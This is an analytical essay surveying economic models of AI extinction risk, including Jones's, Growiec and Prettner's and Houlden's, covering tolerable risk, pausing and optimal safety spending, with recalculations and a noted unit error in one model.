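Faster development is safer in this example because the example includes danger only until development is complete, as Gan's main scenario does. It also assumes that the extra months produce no safety knowledge. If they did, slower development could be safer overall.

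The result also depends on whether we compare risks by a given date or by a given level of technology. Suppose instead that state hazard rises steadily from zero to 0.02 a month as technology advances. Developing at half speed still doubles total state hazard by the time development is complete, from 0.2 to 0.4. But it halves the total over the first 20 months, from 0.2 to 0.1, because the technology is still less dangerous then.

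The same thing happens in Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic version. With ε at 0.001 and consumption starting at subsistence, humanity survives for 177 years on average if consumption grows by 5 percent a year and for 72 years if it grows by 30 percent. But extinction is more likely to come before people are a million times richer if growth is slow. The chance is 85 percent with slow growth and 27 percent with fast growth, because reaching that level takes 276 years at the slower rate and 46 years at the faster one.

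### When people survive

All these ways of modelling an AI catastrophe give the future no value after it happens. That suits extinction, but people could survive the loss of human control that Gan models. If their welfare were half of what it is now, a hazard of 1 percent a year would lower the planner's total from 50 years of present welfare to 42, compared with 33 for extinction. If their welfare were negative, at minus half its present level, the total would be 25. Growiec and Prettner rule out negative welfare for living people by assuming that consumption never falls below subsistence.

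These models also omit partial disasters. An AI system might cause great damage that the economy could repair. The repairs would take resources from consumption for years, but the planner's problem would continue. To include such events, a modeler would have to add damage and recovery alongside the chance of extinction, and decide whether a smaller disaster makes extinction more likely.

Setting v to zero also removes any reason to prepare for life after the catastrophe. In Growiec and Prettner's case of an AI that stops working, people's prospects would depend on the skills and simple machines they had kept. Spending on these would raise v without lowering the hazard, so a planner who assumes that nobody survives would spend nothing on them.

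## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

In his 2023 working paper, Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction for each year it runs. Society decides how long to run it. Running it longer would make any survivors richer but extinction more likely.

### When to switch the AI off

To keep the arithmetic simple, Jones has everything happen at once. Society chooses a number of years, T, and immediately faces the extinction risk for all of them. Survivors then enjoy the consumption that T years of growth would have produced, and consumption stays at that level forever. Expected welfare is

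e^(−mT) × u(C₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where m is the yearly hazard, g is the growth rate with AI and C₀ is today's consumption.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by the proportion g. This adds g × C × u′(C) to welfare in every later year, where u′(C) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. But the extra year also brings a chance m of losing all of u(C) in each of those years. The planner should keep the AI running until the expected loss is as large as the gain:

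m × u(C) = g × C × u′(C).

Rearranging gives the stopping condition

L(C) = g/m, where L(C) = u(C) / (C × u′(C)).

L is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 for the United States today, and it rises as people grow richer if θ is 1 or above. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss apply to the same future years.

With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, g/m is 10, so society should run the AI until L, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches 10. If θ is 1, L equals 6 + ln C, where C is consumption relative to today's, so ln C has to reach 4. Consumption therefore grows 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If θ is 2, L equals 7C − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

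| θ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

(Jones does not report θ = 1.5. That row applies his formula.)

Jones says he made up the 1 percent hazard. If it were 2 percent, g/m would be 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on. In this model, θ affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start. Starting is worthwhile if the yearly hazard is below one-sixth of the growth rate, or 1.7 percent for an AI that brings 10 percent growth.

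When θ is 1, the formula implies that a safer AI leads the planner to accept more total risk, an odd result that Jones does not discuss. Cumulative hazard at the best stopping time is 1 − 6m/g, which rises as the annual hazard m falls. With a hazard of 0.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the hazard falls towards zero, the accepted chance approaches 63 percent. With θ = 2, the accepted chance never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the growth rate and hazard.

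Jones also points out that rich and poor people should disagree about AI, even if they have the same utility function. Suppose θ is 2, growth is 10 percent and the hazard is 1 percent. People who consume half the US average would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. For people who consume twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, so they would never switch the AI on.

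### Growth without AI, and a pause

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead assumes 2 percent growth without AI and lets the risk unfold over time rather than all at once. In one case, these changes shorten the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another, the best choice is never to switch it on.

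We can see why by working out the new stopping condition for θ = 1:

L = (g − g₀)/m − g₀/ρ,

where g₀ is growth without AI. The AI now deserves credit only for the extra growth, g − g₀. Extinction is also a larger loss, because it destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway. With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and a discount rate of 4 percent, L has to rise only from 6 to 7.5, which takes 15 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the right-hand side is exactly 6, so the planner never starts. The discount rate, which made no difference in Jones's version, can therefore decide the matter. According to Houlden, growth without AI matters less if the AI brings growth of 30 percent.

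Houlden then added a six-month pause before deployment, during which safety research lowered the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He found that the pause raised welfare only when θ was low and either the discount rate was also low or the hazard fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and typical losses were around 0.4 percent.

These results look too unfavourable to pausing. With θ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and Houlden's growth rates of 30 percent with AI and 2 percent without, the best plan without a pause is to run the AI for about two and a half years and accept a 2.4 percent chance of extinction. Calculated from the model as Houlden describes it, total welfare rises by about 0.2 percent with a pause that lowers the hazard by a tenth, even after subtracting the loss from delay. That loss is small because the pause only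 postpones a modest benefit by half a year.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code for a related exercise, in which the planner chooses how long to pause. With the error corrected, the planner chooses to pause in additional cases. He also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless people invest in safety research during it.

### A single gamble on infinite consumption

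Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk. Adopting the AI either kills everyone immediately, with some probability, or makes growth permanently faster. Assuming 2 percent growth without AI, Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

The planner in this model counts the welfare of everyone alive at each date, so the weight on the future falls each year by the discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Jones sets this effective discount rate at 2 percent, half of which comes from a death rate of 1 percent a year.

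With θ = 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/C, and lifetime welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With AI and 10 percent growth, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The planner should therefore accept up to a 4.9 percent chance of extinction (1 − 325/341.7).

Some growth theorists have explored a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. Jones considers the best possible case for AI, in which this happens on the first day. With θ = 2, welfare cannot exceed 7 a year, so total welfare rises to 350 and the acceptable extinction risk rises only to 7.1 percent.

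| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

(The row for θ = 1.5 again applies Jones's formula and does not appear in his paper.)

If θ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any extinction risk short of certainty for a chance at infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

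The cautious results for higher θ depend on a fixed ceiling for welfare. Houlden passes on an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise the ceiling. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone, so infinite wealth today can probably buy a better life than it could then. If AI invents things that people cannot buy now at any price, a ceiling based on today's choices could understate the benefits.

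### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table assume that AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises average lifespan from 100 to 200 years. With θ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the lower death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption can raise welfare only up to a limit, while each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before.

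Almost all of the increase comes from medicine. The lower death rate reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a steady stream of welfare is worth 67 years of present welfare instead of 50. This change alone would justify a risk of about 25 percent. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, Jones's formula would give an acceptable risk of 26 percent, so faster growth adds only about three percentage points.

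This result assumes that medicine would make no progress without the AI. If the death rate would have fallen to 0.75 percent anyway, the acceptable risk would be about 18 percent instead of 29. If society could reach a death rate of 0.5 percent without the AI, it would again accept a risk of only a few percent.

The acceptable risk also depends on what happens to births. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, he assumes that a constant number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time. A planner who does not discount would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction for this. The example shows that permanent population growth is not essential, though the benefit still comes from having more people alive.

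If parents had fewer children as lives grew longer, leaving the population's path unchanged, the medical gain would add nothing to the planner's total. One person living for 200 years adds as much to that total as two people living for 100 years each, one after the other. Most people, however, would consider their own death a harm even if someone else were born in their place.

However, Jones's formula can also describe a planner who cares only about people alive today. If we leave out births and set ρ at 1 percent, the effective discount rate is again 2 percent at first and 1.5 percent after the death rate is halved. People alive today would then accept a 29 percent risk of extinction for their own benefit alone.

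Lowering the discount rate widens the gap between the risk that is acceptable when AI reduces mortality and when it doesn't. Jones tries an effective rate of 0.55 percent, assuming that AI makes consumption infinite if it doesn't cause extinction. With θ = 2, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged, because extinction now destroys a longer future. But if AI halves the death rate, the effective rate drops to 0.05 percent. A steady stream of welfare is then worth 2,000 times its annual value instead of 182 times, and the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. This extreme result depends on the population growing half a percentage point faster forever, which no medical advance could guarantee.

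Jones also warns that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but many people think extinction is worse. A planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### Why Growiec and Prettner's figures are so low

Growiec and Prettner study the same kind of gamble in the case where AI takes over economic decisions. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is total welfare without the takeover and W_A is total welfare if the AI turns out to be safe.

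At a discount rate of 3 percent, with annual growth of 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it, they report an acceptable risk of 45 percent for θ = 1, 0.28 percent for θ = 1.5 and about 0.001 percent for θ = 2. (The paper gives 0.0028 percent for θ = 1.5 in one sentence, but 0.28 percent in both the table and the discussion.) With θ = 0.7, welfare with AI is infinite under their formula, so the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

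The figures for θ above 1 are far below Jones's, although the two models are almost the same. Different growth rates cannot explain this, because even infinite consumption justified a risk of only 7.1 percent in Jones's model with θ = 2. The lower figures result from a starting consumption of about 47,000 units.

They say only that they use today's consumption level, but the number follows from their results for θ = 1, where total welfare is

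log C₀/ρ + g/ρ².

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the second term is 333 for growth of 30 percent and 19 for growth of 1.75 percent, so a safe AI adds 314 to welfare. For the acceptable risk to be 45.4 percent, as in the paper's table, 314 must be 45.4 percent of total welfare with AI, which makes the total about 692. Subtracting 333 leaves 359 for log C₀/ρ, so log C₀ is 10.76 and C₀ is about 47,000.

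Because one unit of consumption gives zero welfare in their utility function, the same as death, the choice of unit determines how much a year of life is worth. With θ = 1.5, its value is

L = 2 × (√C − 1),

which is about 430 years of consumption when C is 47,000. Using Jones's figure of $40,000 for yearly consumption, a year of life would be worth $17 million, compared with $250,000 in his calibration. With θ = 2, it would be worth 47,000 years of consumption, or almost $1.9 billion. People who valued their lives this highly would make very different choices about cars, jobs and airbags.

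If we instead assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones does, √C has to be 4, so C is 16. Total welfare with θ = 1.5 is then:

- 66.7 − 2.8 = 63.9 with 30 percent growth;
- 66.7 − 12.9 = 53.8 with 1.75 percent growth.

The acceptable risk is 1 − 53.8/63.9, or about 16 percent. The following table compares the results of this recalculation, which neither paper contains, with the published results. It also covers the case where AI is certain to cause extinction, but only at a later date.

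| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 11 | 430 | 47,000 |
| Acceptable immediate risk, as published | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Acceptable immediate risk if a year of life is worth 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, as published | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Earliest acceptable date if a year of life is worth 6 | 34 years | 63 years | 85 years |

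The change can reverse the planner's decision. Growiec and Prettner cite two estimates of the risk of extinction from AI this century: about 10 percent from the philosopher Toby Ord and about 3 percent from forecasters on the website Metaculus. If we treat these as immediate risks, a planner with θ = 1.5 would reject AI under the published threshold of 0.28 percent but accept it under a threshold of 16 percent. Several well-known AI researchers have given estimates of 20 percent or more, at which the planner would reject AI under either threshold.

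Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that is safe at first but may cause extinction after 50 years because nobody can correct its goals. With θ = 1.5, they report that the planner should accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the limit is about 68 percent. It is so high partly because, at a discount rate of 3 percent, welfare after the first 50 years makes up only about 22 percent of the total.

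The finding that a more patient planner accepts a larger immediate gamble holds for θ = 1, where the acceptable risk rises from 34 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent to 88 percent at 0.2 percent. With θ = 1.5, the same drop in the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. In that case, even slow growth eventually brings people close to the ceiling on utility, so a patient planner gains little from AI getting them there sooner.

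### The level at which life is worth nothing

For θ above 1, there is a simple formula for the risk that infinite consumption would justify if AI had no effect on mortality:

1/(1 + (θ−1)L) × ρ/(ρ + (θ−1)g₀).

The first part is the share of the maximum possible welfare that people have not yet reached, and the second accounts for the progress they would make without AI. With θ = 1.5, the first part is 25 percent if L is 6 but 0.46 percent if L is 430.

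Setting the zero point at subsistence, as Growiec and Prettner do, is reasonable in principle, but the starting value should then be much lower than 47,000. If subsistence costs, for illustration, $800 a year, someone who consumes $40,000 a year has 50 units. With θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 12 years of consumption, and the acceptable risk is about 9 percent.

Jones's method has a different problem. The constant he takes from the value of a statistical life also sets the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. That level is about $100 a year with θ = 1, $2,500 with θ = 1.5, and about $5,700 with θ = 2. Much of the world's population lives on less than $5,700 a year, so with θ = 2 the formula would count their deaths as an improvement.

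With θ = 2, no choice of the constant fits both what people pay for safety and how good life is for the very poor. Lowering the zero point to $800 makes a year of life worth 49 years of consumption, or almost $2 million, and reduces the acceptable risk to about 1 percent. A utility function with only θ and one constant is probably too simple to fit both. The 16 percent figure therefore matches American spending on safety better, but that doesn't make it a better estimate of the risk humanity should accept.

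### Which assumptions decide the answer

To compare the assumptions, we can start with the recalculated result for θ = 1.5 and change one at a time. In this case, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the discount rate is 3 percent, growth is 30 percent with AI and 1.75 percent without it, and AI does not affect mortality.

| Change | Acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
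| None | 16% |
| θ = 1 | 59% |
| θ = 2 | 8% |
| A year of life is worth 12 years of consumption | 9% |
| A year of life is worth 430 years of consumption | 0.28% |
| AI brings 10% growth | 11% |
| AI brings infinite consumption at once | 19% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 12% |
| Discount rate of 0.2% | 4% |
| AI halves the death rate | 30% |

(The last row assumes that the 3 percent discount rate includes a death rate of 1 percent, which AI lowers to 0.5 percent.)

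Better growth forecasts would do little to settle whether the extinction risk from AI is acceptable, unless θ is close to 1. With θ = 1.5, an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich justifies less than twice as much risk as one that brings growth of 10 percent.

Views about future people have a larger effect on the acceptable risk. If only people alive today count, and they weight their own later years the same as the present, their death rate of 1 percent a year acts as the discount rate. They would then accept a 12 percent risk of extinction for faster growth alone, and 56 percent if AI also halved their death rate.

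If later generations count almost as much as the present one, with a discount rate of 0.2 percent, and population size does not depend on how long people live, the acceptable risk is about 4 percent. Medical advances do not raise it. With no discounting, the acceptable risk falls to zero.

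## How much safety spending the models recommend

So far the planner could only accept a risk or refuse it. If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, the planner must instead decide how much to spend on making it less dangerous. Jones's 2025 paper starts from the value of removing a 1 percent risk of death, which is $100,000 a person if a life is worth $10 million. Output per person is about $85,000 a year. If the danger falls within the next two decades, people could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 a year each, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. They should pay at most this much to remove the whole risk, and less to remove only part of it.

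Jones compares this with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, largely by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Valuing a life at $10 million would have justified giving up far more during the pandemic, since avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death would be worth $30,000 a person, or 35 percent of annual GDP per person.

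The comparison has limits. As Jones says, the pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent also counts people who died despite the response, whereas the benefit of the response was the deaths it prevented.

### The planner's choice

The planner in Jones's model chooses safety spending for a single period of about ten years, before a one-time risk of extinction, and maximises

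u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, with c + x = y.

Here y is income, x is safety spending, c is the consumption that remains, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. V is the welfare that people alive today can expect if they survive, and β is the weight the planner gives to it now. Spending is at its best level when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the welfare people lose by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the fall in extinction risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. The planner should spend more on safety as long as the right side is larger.

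Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1−s) = η × δ × v.

Here v is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If η is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

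But η is not a fixed number. It depends on how much society already spends, so Jones needs a curve that gives the risk at every level of spending. His curve can be written as

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X],

where X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The risk without any spending is δ₀, which is 1 percent in the baseline. The share that money can remove is φ, also called the removable share below, and Jones sets it at one half. The last parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate, again one half. A society that spent a year's GDP on safety would therefore lower its risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent.

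### Jones's results

With these settings, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. His other cases change one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Removable share of 20% | 5.9 | 0.93% |
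| Removable share of 80% | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Descendants count | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget because reducing the risk takes less money. This happens, for example, when spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk. In the last case, the planner also values a future population as large as the present one. Each future person counts about twice as much as the average living American, who is around 40 and has already lived half a lifetime.

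Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Counting descendants raised the average to 18.4 percent and lowered the share of simulations with zero spending to 15 percent. Raising the maximum initial risk to 10 percent, without counting descendants, gave an average of 20.7 percent.

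### When the best amount is zero

According to Jones's approximation, the planner should spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where T is the number of years before the danger arrives and WTP is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6. (Jones lowers the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older by then and the benefit comes later.) The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending pays.

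The result can fall below 1 because the risk is low. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent, the result is 0.3, and people have better uses for their money. The result can also fall below 1 because spending removes little of the risk. It would be 0.6 if a year's GDP eliminated only a tenth of the removable risk, or if only a tenth of the risk were removable. The budget is then zero but the danger remains, so the planner might want to reconsider building the AI. Jones's model leaves out that option, which his earlier paper examined.

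### A problem with the units

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check, because the recommended budget costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. The spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million.

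The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. One period in the model lasts ten years, so income in that period is ten years' GDP. Jones sets the value of life at 180 times this income, but 180 is a multiple of one year's consumption. The multiple for a ten-year period should be 18, so the model overstates the benefit of safety spending tenfold.

The mistake is clearest in the condition for zero spending. Removing all the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of that risk, so society would spend a year's GDP for a benefit worth 0.3 of one. The first dollars return slightly more, about 42 cents each, but still lose money. Multiplying by T, which is ten years here, makes the benefit look like 3, but spending for ten years also costs ten times as much as spending for one.

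Correcting the units changes Jones's baseline recommendation to zero. Of the twelve cases in the table, only the one that counts descendants still has a positive recommendation, at about 5 percent of GDP. The share of simulations in which any spending is recommended would fall from 67 percent to roughly 15 percent, or to about half if the initial risk ranged up to 10 percent. The 8 percent average also appears without a correction in Jones's slides from August 2025 and in Gilson's (2026) interview for Stanford's business school.

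Large budgets can still be right if the risk is higher. With a ten-year period, the correction is equivalent to multiplying the initial risk by ten, so the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP for a 10 percent risk and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures for the next decade can keep Jones's conclusion, although the survey was about AI's eventual effects, not the next ten years.

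A safety budget can also be tested without a curve relating spending to risk. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about one-twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Under Jones's baseline curve, it would lower a 1 percent risk by only 0.034 points. If safety work is two and a half times as effective as he assumes, spending 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile even at a 1 percent risk.

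### What complete safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner instead assume that society cannot stop AI, and calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain that it is safe.

One case has a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. These figures were chosen to match the low estimate of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. People would give up at least 10 percent of their consumption each year to avoid both risks. With a discount rate of 3 percent and AI-driven growth of 30 percent, they would give up 25 percent. The share ranges from 12 percent for an impatient planner and slow growth to 98 percent for a patient planner and fast growth. People would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. At a discount rate of 3 percent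 and growth of 30 percent, a danger that builds up with consumption but never exceeds one in a million a year would justify giving up only about 1 percent.

Growiec and Prettner report these results only for θ = 1, at which welfare has no ceiling, whereas they preferred θ = 1.5 for the tolerable-risk figures in the previous section. They explain that with a higher θ, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe, so θ = 1 gives a lower bound.

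When θ is 1, giving up a share z of consumption forever lowers total welfare by −ln(1−z)/ρ. A safe AI is worth 692 units of welfare in the model, so a 10 percent chance of losing it lowers expected welfare by 69.2 units. With ρ at 3 percent, giving up 87.5 percent of consumption forever would lower welfare by the same amount.

The claim about higher values of θ depends on the starting level of consumption, as the tolerable risks did. The following table recalculates what people would pay to avoid a single 1 percent chance of immediate extinction, again with a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent:

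| | With their starting consumption | If a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 19% | 15% |
| θ = 1.5 | 99.5% | 34% |

Setting θ = 1 gives the lower figure, and the starting level matters little in that case. But the planner with θ = 1.5 would give up about a third of consumption, rather than nearly all of it, if a year of life has the value Jones assigns it.

Spending even a third on safety is less of a sacrifice than it sounds when consumption grows by 30 percent a year. Someone who permanently gives up 25 percent of their consumption stays a little less than one year behind where they would otherwise have been, and someone who gives up 87.5 percent stays seven years behind. If consumption grew by 2 percent a year, giving up 25 percent would put them 14 years behind.

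Growiec and Prettner conclude from these results that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". They have shown that safety would be very valuable, but the right budget also depends on what spending can achieve. If no amount of spending could lower the risk, the best budget would be zero, even though people would pay a quarter of their consumption for a solution. If a few billion dollars were enough for a solution, the best budget would be that amount.

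### The case without future generations

Many arguments for reducing extinction risk are longtermist, meaning they rest largely on the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do not need this premise. Many voters reject it, and it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as raising taxes and cutting medical care to pay for permanent underground colonies. A democratic government that imposed such sacrifices would lose the support of most of its citizens.

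"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" applies the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. It covers any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, whether from AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Using published risk estimates, mostly Toby Ord's, it puts an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

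Shulman and Thornley list a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit is then:

- about 181,500 American lives saved on average, since each person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe;
- $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range;
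- $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent, the highest rate that US agencies use.

About 80 percent of this benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which alone exceeds the cost. With less cautious assumptions, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of this plan's money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade, about 3 percent of the itemised cost, so the plan could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On its own, that $10 billion would pay for itself under the same cautious assumptions if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. On Jones's baseline curve, however, it would lower the risk by only about 1 in a million.

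This difference also affects how much the recommended budget changes when future generations are counted. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. That is plausible if a moderate budget buys most of the safety that money can buy. In Jones's baseline with corrected units, however, the best budget is zero when only present people are counted, and counting their descendants raises it to about 5 percent of GDP.

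### What society spends now

Actual spending is far below all of these figures, although nobody has a complete count. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. The software engineer Stephen McAleese made the estimate from grant databases. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's funders, shows that funding has since grown quickly.

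| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $50 million | Work on catastrophic risks from AI, in an older estimate that Growiec and Prettner quote |
| 2024 | a little over $100 million | World spending on existential risk from AI, from grant databases |
| 2025 | over $60 million | Money directed by one organisation, Longview |
| 2026 | about $350 million | Longview again, if the first half of the year is typical |
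| 2026 | $100 million | Planned giving by Macroscopic Ventures |
| 2026 | $20–40 million | Planned giving by the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

Adding these amounts would not give a reliable total, because some are plans and two funders may count the same grant. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving, another large funder, lists publicly under two of its funds, because the amount of its unpublished AI safety grants is unknown. Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Grant figures also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and computing power, which could be a large part of total safety spending.

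One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Even if true spending were $3 billion, several times what the grants suggest, it would be about 1 percent of that sum. The newspaper column puts spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones could justify, but it compares world spending with a share of US output. One percent of world output would be more than $1 trillion.

Jones does not say who should pay. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, Chevalier (2025) suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to its GDP. She considers his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, "incontrovertible".

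Chevalier also had a lower estimate of what people are willing to pay. According to Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, she inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on protection against asteroids. Removing a 1 percent risk would then be worth $7,500 a person, which is less than the cost of spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years. But society may spend little on asteroid protection because governments neglect rare disasters, rather than because people put a low value on avoiding them.

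### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Jones picks his values for φ and ξ without data, and Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk by calling it a low bar. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they consider it plausible that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Researchers can test whether a method makes today's AI systems behave better, but such tests don't measure how much the method lowers the chance of extinction from a later system.

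The shape of the curve is as uncertain as its height. Jones describes effectiveness by what spending a full year's GDP, about $31 trillion in the United States, would achieve, but no one has experience with safety budgets that large. His formula then determines what the first billion dollars would achieve, which is what matters for decisions today because current spending is so small. Safety research might consist of a few cheap, important projects that nobody has funded and many expensive ones of little use. The first few billion dollars could then be an excellent investment, while spending 1 percent of GDP would be a waste.

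The model also places no limit on how quickly a safety programme can grow. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, in 2022. If they had shared $310 billion, each would have had $775 million a year. With a hundred times as many people, each would still have had almost $8 million. Some of the money could go to computing power, since experiments on large models are expensive, but people have to design the experiments and understand the results. New researchers need training from the few who already have experience, so suddenly raising the budget to 1 percent of GDP would probably buy much less safety at first than spending the same total over a longer period.

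These limits apply to research, but society can also reduce the danger by slowing AI development. Gans considers a dramatic slowdown the only method we know at present, though he does not expect one because AI is too valuable economically. Jones also lists a slowdown among the possible strategies, along with concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine. A slowdown would need few extra researchers but would reduce output, as happened during the pandemic. People could give up 4 percent of GDP almost immediately then because doing so mostly meant staying at home.

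Jones's model cannot be used to estimate the size of that cost because it takes the path of income as given. A slowdown would also require cooperation. In his interview with Gilson, Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because the others would continue without it and because it may believe it is safer than they are.

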